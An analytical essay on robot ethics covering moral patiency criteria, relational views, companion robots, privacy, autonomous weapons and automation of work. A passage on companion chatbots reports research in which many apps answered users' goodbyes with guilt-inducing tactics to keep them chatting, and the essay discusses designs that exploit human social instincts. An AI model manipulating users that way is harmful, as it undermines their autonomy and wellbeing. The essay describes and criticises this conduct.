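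Kenneth Goodpaster thought Singer had drawn the boundary of moral consideration too narrowly. He argued that if species is an arbitrary boundary, so is the capacity for pain, and that the only non-arbitrary boundary is being alive, which would include trees. Aldo Leopold, writing decades before either of them, had gone further by treating "the land" as a moral patient, meaning the whole community of animals, plants, soil, rocks and water. He wrote that an action is right if it preserves the integrity, stability and beauty of that community.

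In *Are Mere Things Morally Considerable?* (1980), Hunt turned Goodpaster's argument against him, arguing that being alive is as arbitrary a condition for moral consideration as the other conditions, and that one could just as well choose existing. Anyone who draws the line at a particular condition must justify it philosophically. Kanzaki regards this as the ultimate answer to the question of what deserves moral consideration.

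Whether robots deserve consideration depends on which of these criteria is used. A robot that feels nothing fails Singer's, and even one with feelings might fail Goodpaster's. Leopold includes inorganic things, but only as parts of a natural community, and it is hard to see what a robot dog contributes to one. Hunt's criterion includes every robot, but it also includes ordinary objects such as chairs.

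Hunt is right to ask for a justification, but the criteria don't seem equally arbitrary. Singer can say that kicking a dog makes things worse for the dog, which isn't true of kicking a stone. Goodpaster can make a weaker version of the same claim about a tree, since it can flourish or wither. But existence alone doesn't make a thing capable of being better or worse off.

### Kanzaki's practical test

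Kanzaki doubts that anyone can justify a single criterion for being a moral patient, and says that no ethicist has managed it so far. He suggests that a situation first forces people to include something as a moral patient, and they then propose as the criterion a condition that would help to improve the situation. This reverses the usual picture, in which philosophers first discover what makes something a moral patient and then check which things qualify.

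He supports this with the history of applied ethics. Environmental ethicists began to argue for ecosystems once environmental destruction had become serious, and the case for animal liberation grew out of concern about the pain people were causing animals. Kate Darling, whom Inohara cites, makes the compatible observation that many successful animal protection campaigns and laws relied more on public feeling than on biological criteria.

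Japanese policy on human embryos, which Nemura describes in a different context, fits the proposal even better. In 2004 the government's science council declined to treat an embryo as a person, because that would have made destroying one equivalent to murder, and Japanese doctors perform abortions and fertility clinics discard spare embryos. But the council didn't want to treat embryos as ordinary tissue either, because it feared this would weaken respect for human dignity. It called them the "sprout of human life" and gave them a special status in between.

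This explains persuasively how criteria arise, but it is a less persuasive way of deciding who deserves consideration. Enslaved people, for instance, deserved it long before abolitionists made slavery a political problem. We also need some view about moral patients before we can recognise the situations that are supposed to produce that view. The suffering of a hen in a factory farm is a moral problem only if the hen matters, and a farmer who thinks hens don't matter will see no problem.

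Kanzaki concluded in 2017 that no situation yet required people to treat robots as moral patients, but he left open the possibility of one arising in the future.

Nemura accepts his approach but thinks the situation has already begun to arise. She uses "robot" for any artefact, including a character on a screen, that judges and acts autonomously and can communicate with people in words or gestures. People increasingly give consideration to animals that can communicate with them, so she thinks communicating robots are starting to need a moral position too. She rejects the idea that a researcher could fix a permanent boundary, so she wants provisional ones that people would revise as their practical concerns changed.

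Her argument doesn't quite meet Kanzaki's test. Our dealings with robots have changed, as their talking to us shows, but she doesn't identify any problem for the robots that consideration would fix. The comparison with animals is also doubtful, because a dog's whimper matters to us largely as a sign that the dog is in pain. Nemura makes a more radical suggestion when she discusses *Innocence*, Mamoru Oshii's 2004 animated film. A rescued girl says that she didn't want to become a doll, and the detective Batou asks whether she ever thought about what would happen to the dolls. Nemura takes this as respect for something different from us rather than sympathy for something similar. But Batou is talking about dolls that someone has given souls, so we can't learn much from the scene about robots without souls.

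### The relational view

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the search for a property. In Inohara's account, Coeckelbergh starts from the point that we never ask other people to prove that they are conscious. We interpret how they look and behave, and treat them accordingly. He thinks that ethicists should study our dealings with robots in the same way, without trying to find out what goes on inside them. The Japanese philosopher Shozo Omori had said something similar by 1981. He held that whether a robot, a stone or a human being has a mind depends on how I live with it, not on anything in the thing itself.

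Shimizu (2025) discusses Gunkel's version in a long review article, *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Persons, Things or Something Else?"). Gunkel, following Emmanuel Levinas, reverses the usual order of finding out what a thing is and then deciding how to treat it. In his view, we respond to something first and only afterwards cite its properties to justify our response. He thinks the division between persons and things has always depended partly on who had the power to draw it. Roman law put slaves somewhere between the two, and modern law treats companies as persons.

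Critics say that this view makes anything permissible. Gunkel replies that cultures can revise their standards without giving up standards altogether, and that ethics can allow more than one set of standards. Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the view still relies on properties, since how we relate to a robot depends on what it can do. Gunkel concedes that properties matter, but says they do so only after the relationship has formed.

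Neither reply settles what we ought to do when relationships conflict. Shimizu imagines someone who would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger. Gunkel can explain the feeling, but most of us would say the stranger should come first because she is conscious and the robot isn't. Shimizu suggests that the robot might have a special claim on its owner that nobody else has to recognise. Inohara is more sceptical. Most people don't treat machines as they treat each other, and where some do and others don't, he can't see how we could use the relational view to decide which of them to follow.

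Virtue ethicists offer a simpler reason to treat robots decently. They argue that someone who regularly abuses a humanlike robot may become crueller. That would be a practical problem of the kind Kanzaki has in mind, but it wouldn't make the robot a moral patient, because the concern would be for the abuser's character and the people around them.

Gunkel, who spoke in Tokyo in March 2025, a few days after a workshop at Hokkaido University, maintains that robot rights are already a present question. Shimizu reports two of his examples. One is a European Parliament proposal to make some autonomous robots "electronic persons", and the other is a Pennsylvania law, in force since 2020, that classes delivery robots as pedestrians. These examples do little to undermine Kanzaki's conclusion, because a delivery robot can count as a pedestrian for traffic purposes without anyone caring about it for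 its own sake, just as a company can be a legal person.

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have a welfare of their own. The company said it was highly uncertain about their moral status, but one model had shown what it called apparent distress in tests. As Kanzaki would expect, the company responded to a particular situation without waiting for philosophers to agree on a criterion. But on Singer's criterion, the distress matters only if the model can feel it.

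## Companion robots, privacy, weapons and work

In his 2017 government briefing, Kukita says the practical half of the book covers some new problems and some old ones that get worse as robots spread. He begins in chapter 5 with companion robots such as Sony's AIBO. The chapter's title, 「AIと誠」, is a pun on the 1970s manga *Ai to Makoto* ("Love and Sincerity"), since "ai" is Japanese for love. Critics think these robots lack sincerity.

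### Do companion robots deceive people?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow called companion robots like AIBO unethical because they lead their users into an illusion. In a 2002 paper on robot dogs, he argued that owners can get much comfort from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is, and that we have a weak duty to see the world accurately. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, blames the robots' design, which she thinks deceives users by exploiting the abilities humans evolved for recognising and responding to other social creatures.

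According to Kusano, the chapter gives two replies. The first is that most users enjoy a robot as they would enjoy make-believe with a stuffed toy, so nobody is deceiving them. The second is that if some users do fall for the illusion, it satisfies them, and a utilitarian should count that satisfaction in favour of the illusion. The book compares the illusion to Santa Claus and theme parks. It concludes that social robots aren't wrong in themselves, though particular uses may be.

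The make-believe reply works well for an adult who buys an AIBO for fun, but less well for someone with dementia. Care homes are one of the main places that use robots like the seal-shaped Paro. Santa Claus is also an odd comparison, since small children really believe in him. We tolerate that deception because the parents mean well and the child will grow out of it, whereas a patient with dementia won't. The utilitarian reply applies to the patient, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because the duty he describes, to see the world accurately, doesn't depend on satisfaction.

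Turkle also worries that people who are content with robots will stop seeking human company. Kureha (2024), in *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題* ("Stereotypes and Prejudice against Robot Users"), reports that Kukita's chapter presents an alternative view, in which social robots act as go-betweens for people and don't replace human relationships. In a 2006 study, residents of a care home interacted more with each other after Paro arrived, which gives this view some support.

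Kureha's own complaint is about how philosophers set up the question. Kukita and other writers on robot ethics cite an anecdote from a 2014 book, in which an author sees an old woman in a park looking at the blossom, holding a stuffed-toy robot and talking to it. He finds the sight painful and imagines how lonely she must be. Kureha points out that she might be a former engineer who runs an IT company and knows exactly how she looks to passers-by.

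The evidence doesn't support the stereotype either. Kureha cites a 2021 meta-analysis which found that about a quarter of older people experience loneliness, that severe and lasting loneliness is rare, and that loneliness doesn't increase with age. In a 2022 Japanese government survey, people in their twenties and thirties were the most likely to say they often felt lonely. In another survey, nearly 70% of older people didn't expect a robot to make them less lonely. These findings make it easier to believe that most users are just playing, but they also weaken the utilitarian reply, which depends on robots giving people comfort they want.

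### Kusano's objection

Kusano accepts the chapter's replies for robots like AIBO, but not for future robots that look human. A stuffed toy or a theme park creates its illusion only in a limited setting, whereas people would respond emotionally to humanlike robots everywhere. Somebody designs these robots for a purpose, so companies with enough capital would gain great power over other people's feelings. They could collect data on how people react, learn which behaviour works best and keep updating the robots. A robot might guess what people are thinking without the empathy a human manipulator needs, and display emotions without being moved by them. Kusano says humans evolved to live in society as fish evolved to live in water, so releasing such robots without regulation would pollute our environment.

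He proposes banning companies from collecting data on people's emotions, or at least from using it in robots. He also suggests requiring robots to carry a visible sign that they are robots, or limiting manufacturers to a small set of faces. He takes the second idea from Arthur C. Clarke's fiction, in which robots built by aliens look like Marilyn Monroe, Einstein and other famous people from the past.

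Kukita had raised a similar worry two months earlier, in the Japanese original of an essay on how technologies exploit their users. The English version, *Wheat and Pepper* (Kukita 2023), argues that human psychology has a "security hole". (Pepper is a humanoid robot that SoftBank advertised as understanding emotions.) People depend on cooperation, so they are very sensitive to signs that others will cooperate, and they see those signs even in things without minds. In one experiment, babies too young to talk watched a circle apparently trying to climb a slope while a triangle helped it and a square got in its way. The babies then preferred the triangle. Adults do something similar. When Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance, some viewers thought the kick was unethical, though few people would mind if a watchmaker's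 employee stamped on a watch to show how sturdy it was.

If babies can sympathize with a triangle with eyes, Kusano's rules about appearance probably won't achieve much. Companion chatbots don't even have bodies. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the reply was an attempt to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty. In the researchers' experiments, such replies made people chat for longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

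This is a problem for both of the book's replies. People who use these apps generally know they are talking to software, so the apps don't deceive them about that, but the tactics still work. And a longer conversation isn't evidence of satisfaction if the user stays out of guilt. Kusano was right that the danger is companies steering people's emotions, though the danger arrived without the lifelike bodies he expected. His proposed ban on emotional data is more promising than the rules on appearance, but it may not go far enough, since a company can learn which farewell tactics work by timing the conversations.

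Kukita suggests a milder approach. He writes that we can't patch the human mind like software, but we can treat our response to robots like a craving for sugar, by understanding where it comes from and keeping it under control. This leaves a lot to individual users, especially as he expects social robots to spread despite criticism, because large companies want to sell them and governments see them as a source of growth.

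### Acting as if you hadn't seen

Chapter 6 concludes that the "as-if" view of privacy will be useful in a society full of robots. On this view, respecting people's privacy means acting as if you hadn't seen their personal information. Kusano gives the idea only one sentence, so the examples below are not from the book.

On a hospital ward with only curtains between the beds, patients can't help hearing what the doctor tells their neighbours. On the as-if view, it is enough for privacy that they don't mention it or treat their neighbours differently, even though the information isn't secret. This approach suits household robots because they need to observe people to help them, or even to avoid bumping into them, and would be useless if they were forbidden to see anything private.

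A robot might be better than a person at acting as if it hadn't seen something, since it won't blush or drop hints. But other people can copy and search a robot's video, whereas a neighbour's memory fades and nobody else can access it. If the manufacturer's staff watch the video, the robot's discretion doesn't help much. Everyone with access would have to act as if they hadn't seen it either, and deleting the video would be safer than relying on that.

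It's also unclear how far the pretence should go. If the care robot acted exactly as if it hadn't seen its owner fall in the kitchen, it wouldn't stay closer to her the next night, although she would probably want it to. The rule therefore has to specify for whom and for what purposes the robot should pretend, especially as pretending to her daughter could mean lying.

The view does have one clear advantage over treating privacy as secrecy, because it also covers misuse of information that is never revealed. A robot could keep its owner's secrets and still use them to influence what she buys, in which case it would not be acting as if it hadn't seen them. In his government briefing, Kukita warns that networked AI can collect data from everything people do and use it to tailor the choices it offers them. He thinks this threatens their autonomy even when the system's bias isn't discriminatory.

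### Autonomous weapons

In chapter 7, Kukita argues that there is no basis for thinking autonomous weapons are ethically worse than other weapons. But according to Kusano, he concludes that we must restrict or ban them because they could cause an arms race and change the meaning of acts of war. These claims are compatible, because being killed by a robot may be no worse than being killed by a missile even though the world is worse if every army has such robots than if none does.

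The best-known argument that these weapons are worse in kind, made by Sparrow and others, is that nobody can be held responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Kukita's briefing describes two replies. Jai Galliott proposes that human and non-human agents can share responsibility. Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, who edited a book on drones, want to include the state that uses the weapon and the society that promotes the technology. Kusano doesn't say whether the chapter relies on either reply.

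Sparrow later gave a different argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings, but maintains that it fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. The book's position still seems to hold, because landmines don't recognise anyone's humanity either, so disrespect would be a fault that autonomous weapons share with some much older ones.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could be better than other weapons. As Okamoto summarises his 2009 book, military robots are less likely than soldiers to commit war crimes or fire on the wrong target, so armies should actively develop them. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), Arkin presents fewer civilian casualties as one of the main hopes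 for these systems. He doesn't think a robot needs all human moral faculties to follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, although whether robots can achieve this is still an open question. His case requires only correct behaviour, so it avoids the doubts in chapter 1 about whether a machine can make moral judgements.

The argument about arms races still applies, however. Kukita explains it in *Wheat and Pepper*. People evolved in small groups and feel more empathy for insiders than outsiders. So rival countries each consider it rational to prepare for the other's betrayal, or even to attack first, and each builds more destructive weapons to keep the peace. Kukita calls this a "perverse logic". Everyone would be safer without the weapons, but it is extremely difficult for any country to give them up first. Even if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians in a given battle,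 a race to build them could lead to more battles.

This could be said of every new weapon, but Kukita's example of the AK-47 suggests one reason to treat autonomous weapons differently. The rifle's parts didn't have to fit together precisely, which made it reliable and easy to produce, and it spread from the Soviet army to terrorists and criminals all over the world. Software is even easier to copy. A ban may also be easier to agree on before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons.

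Kusano doesn't explain how they would change the meaning of war. The closest argument in Kukita's other work is about distance. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, describes the history of weapons, from stones to missiles, as an effort to kill from further away, with robots as the latest step. Kukita's paper "Another Case Against Killer Robots" argues that distance between those who act and those they act on will make our norms more rigid, according to its abstract in *Responsibility and agency*, Aarhus University's page of abstracts from a 2014 conference. Kukita thinks this is bad because he regards morality as provisional. The argument also covers robots that carry out executions, which most objections to killer robots in war leave out.

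For example, a soldier ordered to shoot anyone carrying a gun might not fire at a frightened child who has one. If enough soldiers do this, their army may change the rule. A robot that follows the order gives nobody a reason to reconsider it. But soldiers also break the rules when they massacre villagers, and Arkin wants robots because they wouldn't. The disagreement is partly about whether human deviation from the rules of war does more good or harm, and Kukita's abstract assumes an answer without arguing for it. At the same conference, Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson argued that autonomous weapons are "probably good news" because they would reduce suffering and increase accountability without making war more likely.

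Armies have since started using weapons of this kind. In Libya in 2020, government forces used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 against a rival force's retreating vehicles. Nishino writes, in a paper on criminal responsibility published by Japan's defence ministry, that this may have been the first time an autonomous weapon killed someone without a human making the decision.

International talks have moved more slowly. Human Rights Watch called for regulation of autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments have discussed them since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a ban. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but no treaty specifically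 on autonomous weapons is in force.

### Robots at work

Kusano reports that chapter 8 deals with two questions, one about human unemployment and one about robots' rights and duties as workers, but does not give the chapter's answers. Kukita's briefing reviews several books on the subject and gives an idea of the debate at the time.

Mainstream economists reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, because when machines make goods cheaper, people want more of them, and this creates new jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reply with the example of horses. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but engines did the work and the number of working horses collapsed. The same could happen to people, although people can vote for policies to prevent it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee prefer a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, to an unconditional basic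 income, because they think work also gives people pride and companionship. The economist Tomohiro Inoue favours a basic income, which would let people spend their time on what they enjoy.

Kukita objects to the common argument that the problem doesn't matter because technology benefits humanity in the long run. He asks whether today's convenience compensates the people who suffered from industrial pollution. By the same reasoning, better jobs for the next generation wouldn't compensate a fifty-year-old who never works again.

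The clearest warning signs so far concern younger workers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in the same way. The pattern could have other causes, but it suggests that software may threaten office jobs before robots replace many manual workers.

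Losing a job affects more than income. The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, in 人とAIのあるべき関係 ("How People and AI Should Relate"), uses the term "human unemployment" for what may happen if AI surpasses us intellectually and we lose our self-esteem and sense of being irreplaceable. A basic income wouldn't restore either. Deguchi instead proposes that people and AI relate to each other as fellows. Kukita has a related concern about emotional labour, in which workers such as teachers, carers and shop assistants have to manage their own feelings. He expects machines to take over some of this work, and then some of what friends and families do for each other, which would raise the problems of chapter 5 again.

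The most concrete proposal about robot workers in Kukita's briefing comes from the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan. He suggests that robots which learn and act independently could be legally responsible in the way companies are. They could own property, and if a robot harmed someone, a court could punish it by making its purpose harder to achieve.

This would give robots some of a worker's responsibilities without requiring them to be conscious. If a delivery robot injured someone, the victim could claim compensation from the robot's own funds. But the owner might avoid paying for the damage by leaving the robot with very little money, so requiring the owner to insure it would probably protect victims better. Rights are harder to justify. Workers have a right to rest because they get tired, and a right to wages because they need money to live. A robot without these needs would gain nothing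 from either right, unless it were also a moral patient.
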